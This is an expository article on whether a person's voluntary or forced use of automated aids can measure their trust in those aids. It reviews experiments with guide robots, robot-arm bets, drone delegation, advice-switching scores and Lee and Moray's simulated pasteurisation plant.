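# Forced and Voluntary Reliance on Automation as a Behavioural Measure of Trust

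## Trust, reliance and what makes reliance voluntary

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process, usually in work that a person once did or could still do. Pilots with autopilots, plant operators who run pumps through automatic controllers, and drivers whose cars can park themselves all have to decide how much to leave to the machine. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, have asked what part trust plays in that decision. They cannot observe trust directly, so a common method is to offer people an automated aid, let them choose whether to use it, and treat the amount of use as a sign of trust.

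Reliance on automation can measure trust only if the person could have chosen not to use it. Much automation does not allow that choice. An employer may require the system, its designer may have provided no way to turn it off, or an experimenter may switch on an aid without giving the participant a say.

Trusting automation too much or too little can do harm. Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in Automation*, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first failure misuse (relying on automation when one should not) and the second disuse (rejecting automation that works).

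In a simple example, an operator has to keep a cursor on a drifting target, either by hand with a joystick or by pressing a button that lets an automated aid do the tracking. The operator also has to watch a second display for warnings, so handing over the tracking frees some attention. The aid is good but occasionally loses the target.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary. If an automated aid never lost the target it was tracking, or if losing it had no consequences, the operator would have no occasion to trust or distrust the aid.

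Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do a task or make a decision. To distinguish it from trust, Lee and See borrow a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator who believes that the aid lost the target twice in the last ten minutes (the belief) becomes wary of it (the attitude), plans to track by hand for a while (the intention), and takes the joystick (the behaviour). Trust is an attitude in this scheme, and it does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the aid and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without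 the automation.

Lee and See list authors who define trust differently, some as an intention and others as the behaviour itself or the vulnerability that results from it. If trust were the behaviour itself, using an aid would be the same as trusting it. Lee and See object that such a definition confuses the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour, and their objection seems sound. For example, an operator who lets an aid run because both hands are busy does not necessarily trust it more.

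Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe reliance as choosing to use an autonomous agent when some risk is involved, and they call it a proxy for trust. They write that reliance and trust generally rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. Their definition makes reliance a choice, so "forced reliance" would be a contradiction in terms. Under the broader usage, reliance means letting the automation do the task for whatever reason, so it can be voluntary or forced.

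### Compliance, delegation, intervention

The word "use" covers several different acts. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures of trust in the research literature, nine of them behavioural. They define the main behaviours separately.

Compliance is doing what the automation recommends or responding to its alarm. An operator complies, for example, by widening the view when the aid flashes a message that the target is about to leave the screen. Reliance, in Kohn and colleagues' narrow sense, is passive, meaning that the operator leaves the aid alone when no alert sounds. Delegation is handing over a task that one could have done oneself, as when the operator presses the button. Intervention is taking the task back. Verification is checking the automation's work, for instance by glancing at the cursor every few seconds. Reliance in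 the broad sense includes delegation, leaving the aid alone, and compliance when the operator bases the decision on the recommendation.

These acts are not equally good evidence of trust. Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a strong sign, because the person must act to delegate and gives up control by doing so. Leaving the aid alone is weaker evidence, because the operator may trust it or may just be too busy with the warning display to intervene. Workload also affects intervention, which is easier for someone with little else to do. Kohn and colleagues cite a proposal by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray that operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control, so they take over only when their distrust is strong enough to overcome that reluctance. If so, an operator with mild distrust would not intervene, and this measure would not distinguish them from one who is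 content.

Compliance is hard to interpret as trust when the operator already agrees with the automation. If an aid recommends widening the view and the operator was about to do that anyway, the action is recorded as compliance but is no evidence of trust. Some researchers therefore ask for the person's own judgement first and count only the cases in which it differs from the automation's.

### Why the alternative matters

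The same reasoning applies to use in general, as a theory of trust between people at work helps to show. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. A person is exposed to loss only by acting on this willingness, a step they call "risk taking in relationship".

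In their model, a person takes a risk only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. So when the operator presses the button, an observer learns that trust exceeded perceived risk at that moment, and a refusal shows that it fell short. The observer cannot tell from either choice how much trust there was, since the same operator with the same trust may hand over a practice target to the automation and keep a real one.

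Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, reach a similar view from cognitive science. They treat trust as a matter of degree and delegation as a yes-or-no decision. They add that people have a personal limit on acceptable damage and will not risk a loss beyond it, however unlikely the loss or large the gain. An operator with such a limit may refuse an aid they rate very highly.

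If the operator has no joystick, the aid tracks the target whatever the operator thinks of it. The operator may still compare trust with risk, but the comparison doesn't affect whether the aid is used. Mayer and colleagues noted that control mechanisms and a lack of alternatives can lead a party to cooperate without trust. For example, an employee may work smoothly with an untrustworthy colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. The manager removes the employee's risk, but the operator without a joystick is worse off because the target could still be lost. The operator's reliance also lacks the willingness that the definition of trust requires.

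In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks an operator is equally likely to have high or low trust in the aid. An operator with high trust hands over the tracking on 80% of occasions, and one with low trust on 30%. After seeing one hand-over, the observer should put the probability of high trust at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. After seeing one refusal, the observer should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. Without the joystick for manual tracking, both kinds of operator use the aid every time, so the probability stays at 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, however many trials the observer sees.

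All the information in this example comes from the gap between 80% and 30%. The gap closes if the alternative is removed, if it is so unpleasant that nobody takes it, or if the aid is so convenient that even people who distrust it use it. For reliance to count as voluntary, the person must therefore have had a usable alternative and been able to take it without excessive burden. Having a joystick on the desk is not enough. An operator who never learned to track by hand has no usable alternative, and neither does one who needs five seconds to take over but has only two.

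People can still trust an aid they are obliged to use. Castelfranchi and Falcone count a belief about dependence among the beliefs that make up trust. This can be the strong belief that I need the other agent, or the weaker belief that I could manage without it but do better by relying on it. Someone who needs the aid may think it excellent, but an observer can't tell this from the fact that they use it. One can also object that an operator who is free to choose has no safe option. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that a person who does not delegate does not run the risk. This is true of the risk that the aid will fail, but the operator can also lose the target by hand, as Kohn and colleagues point out for such tasks in general. The operator is then comparing the risk of failing with the aid to the risk of failing without it, so self-confidence also affects the choice.

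### Trust and confidence

The sociologist Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988, distinguishes trust from confidence. In his account, people trust when they choose one course over others even though someone else's actions may disappoint them, and are confident when they consider no alternatives. People who hire a babysitter for the evening trust the babysitter, because they considered the risk and could have stayed in. People who leave home every morning without thinking of taking a weapon are confident that nobody will attack them.

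Confidence and trust also differ when things go wrong. People whose confidence is disappointed look for the cause outside themselves, whereas people whose trust is disappointed look at their own choice and perhaps regret it. If the aid loses the target, an operator who turned it on may regret doing so, but one who found it already running and could not stop it can blame the aid or whoever installed it.

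Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence by how people see their situation, and a relation can change from one to the other. Confidence may become trust when people can avoid the relation, or think they can. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust, which becomes confidence again when voters come to think that voting changes nothing. Going to the doctor can be either, depending on whether the patient sees it as a decision. It follows that an off switch does not make reliance on automation a matter of trust if the operator doesn't know the switch exists.

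Taken strictly, Luhmann's usage would mean that a forced user can have confidence but never trust. Lee and See's definition has no such limit, since an attitude can exist without an occasion to act on it, and this makes it more useful for asking whether trust grows under compulsion. Luhmann also holds that trust is possible only where the damage may exceed the advantage sought. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject that restriction, which they find in the work of the psychologist Morton Deutsch, and argue that small risks also need some trust, only less. Their view matters for laboratory research on trust, where a participant may lose only a few points for a lost target.

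### Degrees between free and forced

Reliance can be more or less voluntary, with free and forced at the ends of the scale. The familiar "levels of automation" scale instead grades how much the machine does, and *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as running from full manual control to complete automation. The two scales can vary separately, since an employer can impose a very modest aid and a driver can freely choose a car that does nearly everything.

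When reliance is most voluntary, each trial starts with nothing selected, and the operator must either take the joystick or press the button. The two actions take about the same effort, and either one is evidence about the operator's trust, within the limits already described.

In the next case, the aid is tracking by default when the trial begins, and the operator can switch it off with a click. Leaving it on is poor evidence of trust, because an operator who trusts the aid and one who never thought about it behave alike. Switching it off is better evidence of low trust than refusing the aid was under free choice. To continue the invented numbers, suppose that 95% of high-trust operators and 70% of low-trust operators leave the aid on. If the observer initially puts the probability that an operator has high trust at 50%, it rises only to 58% when the operator leaves the aid on, but falls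 to 14% when the operator switches it off.

In prompted use, the display offers to let the aid take over, and the operator accepts or declines. A prompt has an advantage over a default because the operator has to answer it. But it also works as a recommendation. Accepting may show trust in the aid's tracking, compliance with its timing, or a wish to clear the message from the screen. The observer also learns only about the moments when the prompt appeared, which may not be when the operator would have handed over control unprompted.

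In some arrangements, operators must use the aid but may override it. For example, the aid may handle a tracking task unless something goes wrong and the operator takes control. An override is strong evidence that the operator distrusts the aid at that moment, but little can be inferred from the absence of one. How voluntary the reliance is depends on how much effort an override takes. If the operator only has to move the joystick, the aid is close to being a default. If every override requires a written explanation to a supervisor, few operators will override the aid over a mild doubt, and their reliance is effectively forced.

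When reliance is fully forced, the operator must use the aid and cannot override it. The use rate is 100% by design, so an observer can infer nothing about trust from it. Any evidence of trust must come from other measures, such as the operator's reports or how often the operator checks the cursor.

Moving an operator along this scale might also change trust itself. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, taking a risk on another party improves a person's view of that party if it turns out well and worsens it if it turns out badly. A forced user sees the same successes and failures without having taken the risk, and on Luhmann's account has less reason to blame their own judgement when the aid fails. The theories do not settle whether this makes trust slower to form or slower to break.

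This raises three questions. How well does people's use of automation measure their trust when they are free to choose? Does forcing them to rely on it change how their trust develops? And how can a study distinguish a rise in trust from the effect of a rule that raises use, when both can leave the same record of an operator using the aid?

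## How experiments offer a choice and score it

Researchers who want to infer trust from use must first decide what participants can do instead of relying on the automation, what they give up by doing so, and which of their actions to record. The same rate of use can mean different things depending on these decisions. If 70% of participants follow a robot, that is weak evidence of trust when they had no real chance of succeeding alone, and better evidence when they could have done nearly as well without it.

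### Following a robot or going alone

The simplest task has one decision per round. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people recruited online to find the exit of a virtual maze that resembled an office building. Participants did this twice, in different mazes, and chose before each round whether to be led by a guide robot or search alone.

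The researchers gave the robot one of three behaviours. An efficient robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A circuitous robot tried many other routes and needed about 90 seconds. An incorrect robot went to a corner with no exit and stopped there. The robot behaved the same way in the second round, though participants did not know that it would. The researchers had ruled out subtler failures after pilot tests, because participants were too slow to notice them and some followed a robot on a fruitless search for more than 15 minutes.

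Robinette and colleagues ran this task twice, with different stakes. In the bonus experiment, 106 people could earn $1 in each round by getting out within 30 seconds. After that, the bonus shrank to nothing over the next minute. Before the first choice, the researchers told them that people typically earned about $1.00 with a fast robot, about $0.50 without a robot and about nothing with a slow robot. In the emergency experiment, 129 people had to leave a building within 60 seconds to "survive". They read that about half of people survived without the robot.

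After each round, participants could agree or disagree that they had trusted the robot when they made their decision, or answer that trust was not involved. The researchers added the third option because some people in the pilot tests thought that disagreeing meant they actively distrusted the robot. The researchers counted only agreement as trust.

Before they knew anything about the robot, 85% of people in the bonus experiment and 70% in the emergency accepted it. Some who refused in the emergency wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The researchers kept recruiting until 30 people had used each type of robot in the first round, for a total of 90 users per experiment. The table gives these users' choices and reports in the second round. It combines the circuitous and incorrect robots because the type of failure made no significant difference.

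| Second round | Used the robot again | Reported trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, after efficient guidance | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, after failed guidance | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, after efficient guidance | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, after failed guidance | about 50% | about 35% |

In the emergency, use and reported trust moved together. Use was 47 percentage points lower after bad guidance than after good guidance, and trust was 55 points lower. In the bonus experiment, trust was 40 points lower, but use was only 13 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The phi coefficient is a correlation for two yes-or-no variables that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. For use and trust, it was 0.75 in the second round of the emergency and 0.42 in the second round of the bonus experiment.

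The participants' comments help explain the weaker link. Of the 60 people who had followed a failing robot for a bonus, 42 chose it again, and 20 of those 42 did not report trusting it. Twelve of the 20 gave curiosity as their reason. Money was the most important motive for only about half of all participants in that experiment, and the rest divided almost evenly between saving time and having fun. Curiosity also led some people to give up a robot that guided them efficiently. Three of the five who did so wanted to try the maze themselves.

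Robinette and colleagues conclude that small bonuses may be a flawed way to create risk in research on trust. Their two experiments suggest this but cannot establish it, because the emergency differed from the bonus task in more than the stakes. The emergency also had a robot with waving arms and an emergency sign, and a 60-second limit that a robot needing 90 seconds could not meet. The estimated 13-point gap in use is also imprecise. With 30 people in one group and 60 in the other, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 31 points, so failure may have reduced use substantially even when only a bonus was at stake.

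Another weakness is that participants answered the trust question after the round, when they had already seen how the robot performed. Users of a bad robot had seen it fail once when they made their second decision, but twice when they reported on that decision. Some may have trusted the robot when they chose it and denied it afterwards. Finally, nobody was in danger, and in a physical evacuation exercise published in 2016, the same group found that people followed a robot even after it had made a mistake.

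Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) defend the yes-or-no format in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, an earlier report on this work. They argue that many important situations offer little middle ground; for example, a person either gets into a self-driving car as a passenger or does not. This is a good reason to record the decision as yes or no, though the trust behind it is still a matter of degree.

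### Betting on the robot or on a coin

The maze choice also depended on how well participants thought they could do alone. Someone who cares only about the bonus and expects to earn the typical 50 cents alone should follow the robot if it seems more likely than not to be fast. Someone with a poor sense of direction, who expects to earn only 20 cents, should follow even a robot with a 30% chance of being fast. Nine of the 42 people who went back to a failing robot for a bonus wrote that it did better than they would have done alone. They may have thought the robot was bad at the task but that they were worse.

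A bet can keep the participant's own skill from affecting the choice. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 online participants videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot's success or a fair coin, and they lost the $2 if their choice failed.

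Betting on the robot and betting on the coin put the same amount at risk and take the same effort, and the participant only watches in either case. Someone who wants to keep the money should therefore choose the robot if they think it has more than a 50% chance of succeeding. Their own skill at moving bottles makes no difference, and a general dislike of risk shouldn't either, since both bets lead to the same two outcomes. Skill does matter when the alternative to automation is doing the task by hand. Suppose two operators both think an automated aid will hold a target 70% of the time, but one expects to hold it by hand 90% of the time and the other 50%. The first takes the joystick and the second presses the button for the aid, though both would bet on the aid against a coin.

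A person who thinks the robot has a 55% chance of succeeding and one who thinks it has a 99% chance would both bet on the robot. Violette and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5. They made the rating positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, and called this score perceived reliability. A participant who bets on the robot with confidence 4 and then, after the robot fails, on the coin with confidence 2 goes from +4 to −2, a change of −6.

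The first bet was a baseline. Participants then saw one of eleven videos: a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. After the second bet they watched a successful video, made a third bet, and watched another success. Finally, they answered a question about the robot's future chances, with no money at stake.

The score fell by 3.40 points on average after a "slip", in which the gripper failed to open and pushed the bottle, and by 2.46 after a "lapse", in which the arm froze for 15 seconds. Mistakes about what to move generally lowered the score less. It fell by 1.68 when the robot put a marker in a mug and by 0.67 when it threw away a stapler, and it barely changed (+0.19) when the robot threw away a reusable thermos. The evidence for a ranking is weak, because a preregistered test across the five failures did not meet the study's threshold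 for strong evidence after correction for multiple testing (q = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05).

The difference between failure and eventual success was much clearer. The score fell by 1.64 on average after videos with only a failure, and rose by 1.12 after videos that ended in success, whether or not a failure came first. After two more successful videos, 95% of all participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3, but the average score was still lower among those whose first video showed only a failure (3.88) than among the rest (4.58).

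This method has limits too. The confidence rating is a self-report with no money attached, so the score is less objective than the bet. In the thermos condition, 42% of participants thought the robot had succeeded, but the payment depended on the researchers' definition of success. Some people may also dislike betting on unknown odds and prefer a coin to a robot they think is slightly better.

Betting on a robot also differs from relying on it, because the robot attempts the task whichever option the participant picks. Violette and colleagues deliberately measured perceived reliability instead of trust. Their method shows how people rate a robot's chances of success, but predicting whether they would use the robot also requires knowing how they rate their own chances.

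An older method, the economic trust game, gives participants a graded choice instead of a yes or no. In this game, which Kohn and colleagues include among their behavioural measures, a person receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. Researchers usually run the game after the main task, so it measures the trust that has built up by then, not how trust changed during the task.

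### Switching between manual and automatic control

Operators of real automation rarely make one decision and live with it. In an allocation task, they can move between manual and automatic control as often as they like. Kohn and colleagues cite a well-known example by Lee and Moray, in which operators ran a pasteurisation process that had automatic controllers, with a performance bonus at stake. Refusing the automation costs the operator effort and attention. The experimenter records each change of mode and its time, and can then calculate a use rate in either of two ways:

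use rate by trials = trials in which the person uses the automation ÷ trials in which they could choose

use rate by time = time under automatic control ÷ total time in which they could choose

The use rate by trials can differ widely from the use rate by time. Suppose an operator tracks targets in ten trials of 60 seconds, and in eight of them uses the aid for the first 10 seconds before taking the joystick. The use rate is 80% by trials but only 13% by time (80 seconds out of 600). The denominator should leave out any period when the automation was unavailable or compulsory, because the operator had no choice then.

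The same use rate can also result from very different behaviour. One operator lets the aid track for six minutes, sees it lose the target, and works by hand for the remaining four. Another turns the aid on and off whenever the warning display gets busy, and also uses it for six minutes out of ten. Both have a use rate of 60%, but the first operator's switch to manual looks like a loss of trust, while the second operator's switching looks like a response to workload. To distinguish them, a researcher needs the times of the switches and a record of what happened just before each one.

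Recording the mode every second for ten minutes gives 600 data points, but not 600 separate decisions. Operators are reluctant to switch, so one may stay in the same mode long after their trust has changed. For the same reason, the starting mode can affect the use rate, so a careful experimenter would start half of the participants in each mode.

### Delegating to a robot at a price

In some tasks, the experimenter sets an explicit penalty for refusing to rely on the automation. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In each scenario, the drone could go to one of two locations. In the searching task, for example, one location might have more targets but worse weather. Participants could let the drone decide, or give up 3 points to choose the location themselves.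 High scorers had a chance of an extra $10.

The researchers varied how capable the drone was and how much risk it took. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and 66% of the time in thunderstorms, whereas a less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Participants saw the outcomes of five searching scenarios, then faced three mapping and three firefighting scenarios without seeing the outcomes. They had to apply what they had learned about the drone to tasks they had not watched it perform.

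Throughout the game, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how capable the drone was, how much it preferred risky options, and how much they trusted it overall. Among the 200 people who thought they were working with a robot, the ratings of capability and risk preference both helped to predict reported trust, but reported trust alone predicted delegation poorly. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models by the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a model fits the data with a penalty for each added variable, where lower is better. A model with only reported trust scored 82 points worse than their full model. Removing the drone's perceived attitude to risk from the full model worsened the score by 84 points, and removing its perceived capability worsened it by 39.

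Much of the difference came from whether the drone's apparent preference for risk matched the participant's. People who preferred the riskier location delegated more often to a drone they thought was risk-taking, while cautious people delegated to it less often. Someone could therefore think a drone very good at finding targets and still take over because it was about to go to a location they didn't want.

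The other 200 participants believed that another person was making the drone's decisions, though the same software made them. They reported higher trust than the robot group did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they delegated. The choice may have been too coarse to pick up a modest difference in trust, or people may be more willing to express trust in a person than to act on it.

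The 3-point fee for taking over affects what each choice means. A participant who thinks their own location is worth 2 points more than the drone's will still delegate, because the fee is larger than the gain. Delegation is therefore compatible with mild distrust. Paying to take over, like switching off a default, is stronger evidence of disagreement than a free refusal would be. Lowering the fee from 3 points to 1 would probably reduce delegation without any change in trust.

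Xie and colleagues also asked participants, before each decision, where they would send the drone themselves and where they expected it to go. A participant who expects the drone to choose the same location has no reason to give up 3 points to send it there, so letting it decide in that case isn't evidence of trust in its judgement. The participant has to choose between the drone's judgement and their own only when the two locations differ.

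### Accepting or rejecting advice

The same problem affects advice tasks, in which an aid suggests an answer and the person decides on the final one. Suppose the operator with the tracking task has to judge whether each of 100 signals on the second display is a real warning or a false alarm. A second aid suggests an answer for each signal. The operator can reject it, and the only risk in doing so is being wrong.

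In a one-step version, the operator sees the signal and the aid's verdict together and then answers. In a two-step version, the operator answers first, sees the verdict, and can then change the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on artificial intelligence at the right moments, and found that 20 used a version with two or more steps. They define the two common scores as follows:

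agreement fraction = final answers that match the aid's ÷ all answers

switch fraction = answers the person changes to match the aid's ÷ first answers that differ from the aid's

Suppose the operator's first answer matches the aid's for 60 of the 100 signals. For the other 40, the operator switches to the aid's answer 24 times and keeps the original answer 16 times. The final answers match the aid's in 60 + 24 = 84 cases, so the agreement fraction is 84%. The switch fraction is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%.

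Agreement overstates reliance because it includes the 60 cases in which the operator would have given the same answer without the aid. If m is the share of first answers that match the aid's and s is the switch fraction, then agreement is m + (1 − m) × s, provided that nobody abandons an answer the aid supports. Here that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Agreement therefore rises when more first answers match the aid's, even if nobody takes its advice.

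The agreement fraction can make a person who ignored the aid seem to have relied on it more than a person who often switched to its answer. An expert whose first answer matches the aid's in 90 of 100 cases, and who never switches in the other 10, has an agreement fraction of 90% and a switch fraction of 0%. A novice whose first answer matches in 40 of 100 cases, and who switches in 36 of the other 60, has an agreement fraction of 76% and a switch fraction of 60%.

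The one-step version does not collect a first answer, so researchers cannot calculate the switch fraction. An agreement fraction of 84% could correspond to any switch fraction from 0% (if all the matches would have happened anyway) to 84% (if none would have). Researchers can estimate the average m from a control group that works without the aid, but not each participant's m.

The two-step version has drawbacks too. People who have to answer first can't use the aid to avoid the work of making a judgement, which is one of the main reasons to use automation. They may also be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. The switch fraction is based on fewer trials, because it counts only disagreements. With 40 disagreements and a switch fraction of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and it would be wider for an expert who disagreed with the aid only 10 times.

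The switch fraction also doesn't show whether the person was right to switch. Suppose the aid was right in 28 of the 40 disagreements and the operator's first answer was right in the other 12. One operator switches in 20 of the 28 cases and 4 of the 12. Another switches in 14 of the 28 and 10 of the 12. Both switch 24 times, but the first mostly follows the aid when it is right, while the second gives up nearly all of their own correct answers. Raees and Papangelis recommend measuring the two situations separately. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the aid's answer when it is right and they are wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the aid is wrong. The first operator scores 71% and 67%, and the second scores 50% and 17%.

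Researchers often use switching as a measure of trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), for instance, measured laypeople's trust in a model both by how often they revised their predictions to match the model's and by asking them how much they trusted it. But studies can use the same names for different calculations. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) adapted the two fractions for videos of a self-driving car. Each of the 42 participants watched 30 videos in each of three sessions. Each video paused before a hazard, and participants answered whether they would like to take over. They then saw what the car did and could change their answer.

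Ayoub and colleagues calculated agreement from the first answers instead of the final ones, and divided the number of switches by all trials instead of only by disagreements. With their method, the 100 signals in the example would give an agreement of 60% instead of 84%, and a switch fraction of 24% instead of 60%. Readers would have to recalculate these figures before comparing them with those of a study that used the standard formulas.

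The agreement fraction also depends on the car's performance. The researchers coded the car's "decision" as whether it would fail, and in the last 20 videos of a session it failed once, four times or six times. A participant who never wanted to take over in these videos would therefore have an agreement fraction of 95%, 80% or 70%, even though their willingness to rely on the car was the same in all three cases. Since participants could revise their answers only after seeing the car succeed or crash, a revised answer may reflect hindsight more than their trust beforehand.

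### What each task can detect

The table compares the tasks by what people can refuse, what refusal costs, and how often the researcher learns something about trust.

| Task | Alternative | Cost of refusing | Choices per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide robot, Robinette and colleagues | Search alone | No fee; success depends on own skill | 2 |
| Bet, Violette and colleagues | Fair coin | None; the same $2 is at risk | 3 with money, 1 without |
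| Manual or automatic control | Work by hand | Effort, attention and switching | Any number, at any time |
| Drone, Xie and colleagues | Choose the location | 3 points | 11 |
| Two-step advice | Keep the first answer | Chance of being wrong | One per disagreement |

A single decision at the start is a good measure of how willing people are to rely on something unfamiliar, because experience has not yet influenced them, but it is poor at detecting small changes. If someone would follow a robot whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, a failure that lowers their estimate from 90% to 60% won't change their choice. The signed confidence score could show that fall. Robinette and colleagues could detect a change in use only when people switched between following and refusing, so they needed groups of 30 or more to see a difference.

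Repeated choices let a researcher see how one person's behaviour changes after a failure. But each choice also influences the next. Someone who declines the guide robot reveals what they think of it without finding out how it would have performed. An allocation task gives the finest record of timing, though the operator's reluctance to switch can delay the response. In advice tasks, the number of useful observations depends on how often the person and the aid disagree, which the researcher can control only by choosing the signals.

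The scores are not interchangeable. Kohn and colleagues point out that deciding whether to comply with an aid's recommendation is simpler than deciding whether to take control from an autonomous system, and that this may make the two behaviours incomparable. A use rate of 60% in a tracking task includes every occasion on which the operator let the aid work, for whatever reason, while a switch fraction of 60% in an advice task includes only those on which the operator gave up their own answer.

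Kohn and colleagues also warn against replacing a series of choices with its average. A person who complies with an aid four times out of five has a rate of 0.8 whichever recommendation they rejected. Rejecting the first may mean they started out cautious and then came to trust the aid, while rejecting the last may mean they had just seen it fail.

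## Why people choose to rely: trust, self-confidence, effort and stakes

A use rate shows how often people chose to use automation, but not why. An operator may track a target by hand because they distrust the automated aid, but also because they are good with a joystick, find the aid a nuisance to set up, or don't much mind losing the target. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name trust, mental workload and risk as influences on voluntary use. They add that these factors interact and that use is hard to predict because people differ so much.

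### From expected results to a choice

Someone deciding whether to hand over a task can start by comparing the likely results. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) predicts that use depends on the difference between the reliability of the aid and that of manual work. The operator knows neither figure and has to estimate both. The estimate for the aid is a large part of trust, and the estimate for manual work is self-confidence. An operator who thinks the aid has a 70% chance of holding the next target, and that they have a 60% chance of holding it by hand, has reason to use the aid on this comparison alone.

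Effort also affects whether people rely on an aid. Using the aid means setting it up, checking on it and taking over if it fails, while tracking by hand takes attention away from the warning display. The net effort of using the aid is the difference between the two, and it is negative when the aid saves more work than it creates.

The stakes determine how much a better result is worth. If holding a target earns 20 cents, the aid's 10-point advantage is worth 2 cents. The operator should use the aid if its net burden feels like losing 1 cent, and work by hand if it feels like losing 4 cents. If a target earns 80 cents, the same advantage is worth 8 cents, and the aid is worth using in both cases. Higher stakes can also reduce use. If an operator thinks the aid is slightly worse than they are but uses it to save work, they have more reason to take the joystick when losing a target costs more.

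The cost of an error may also depend on whether the operator or the aid makes it. Suppose an operator who loses the target by hand notices at once, and the error costs 20 cents, but the aid loses the target without warning, and the error costs 30 cents. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 30 = 9 cents with the aid and 0.4 × 20 = 8 cents by hand, so working by hand is better even though the aid fails less often.

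People rarely do such sums, and the same person may choose differently on two similar occasions, so it makes sense to describe the choice as a probability. A simple rule for illustration is:

P(rely) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(T − S − c)))

Here T is trust and S is self-confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. c is the net cost of using the aid, which in this example is the effort divided by the value of a success (1/20 = 0.05 or 4/20 = 0.20). The sensitivity k determines how sharply the choice responds to T − S − c. When T − S − c is zero, the person is equally likely to use the aid or not. The rule simplifies trust by treating it as an estimate of success.

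With k = 10, T = 0.7 and S = 0.6, the operator uses the aid about 62% of the time if the cost is 0.05, but only about 27% of the time if it is 0.20. An observer who assumed the cost was still 0.05 would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen from 0.70 to 0.55. With the cost at 0.05, a rise in self-confidence from 0.60 to 0.75 would reduce use by the same amount.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

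Much of the evidence that people weigh trust against self-confidence comes from John Lee and Neville Moray's pasteurisation experiments, in which people ran a simulated orange-juice plant into which the researchers introduced faults. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that in the experiment published in 1992, each participant rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days.

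Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee used participants' ratings of trust and self-confidence to model how they divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers. This time-series model related each trial to the ones before it and allowed for each person's standing bias towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and the individual biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it.

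If people check an aid more often when they distrust it, as the last finding suggests, distrust also makes the aid more work to use. A drop in trust would then reduce use through both T and c in the rule above, and an observer who ignored the checking would overestimate the drop in trust.

The high percentages do not show how much trust contributed. Gao and Lee (2006) explain in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* that use in Lee and Moray's 1994 time-series model depended on the difference between trust and self-confidence, but also on individual bias and previous use. Someone who used a controller in the last trial will often use it in the next one out of habit or convenience, so a model that includes previous use can fit well even if the ratings add little.

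Lee and Moray also found that people seldom used a controller for only part of a trial. They tended to use it throughout when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and not at all when it was lower. Gao and Lee reproduce this pattern with a model in which a person's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. The person switches to automation only when the preference rises above a threshold, and back to manual control only when it falls below the negative of that threshold. On data from a 2002 study of 24 people running a similar plant, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how use was distributed across people and trials.

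A threshold of 0.27 suited those data. With that threshold, an operator who is using the automation and whose trust exceeds their self-confidence by 0.3 will keep using it until trust is 0.27 below self-confidence, so trust could fall by half a point without any change in use.

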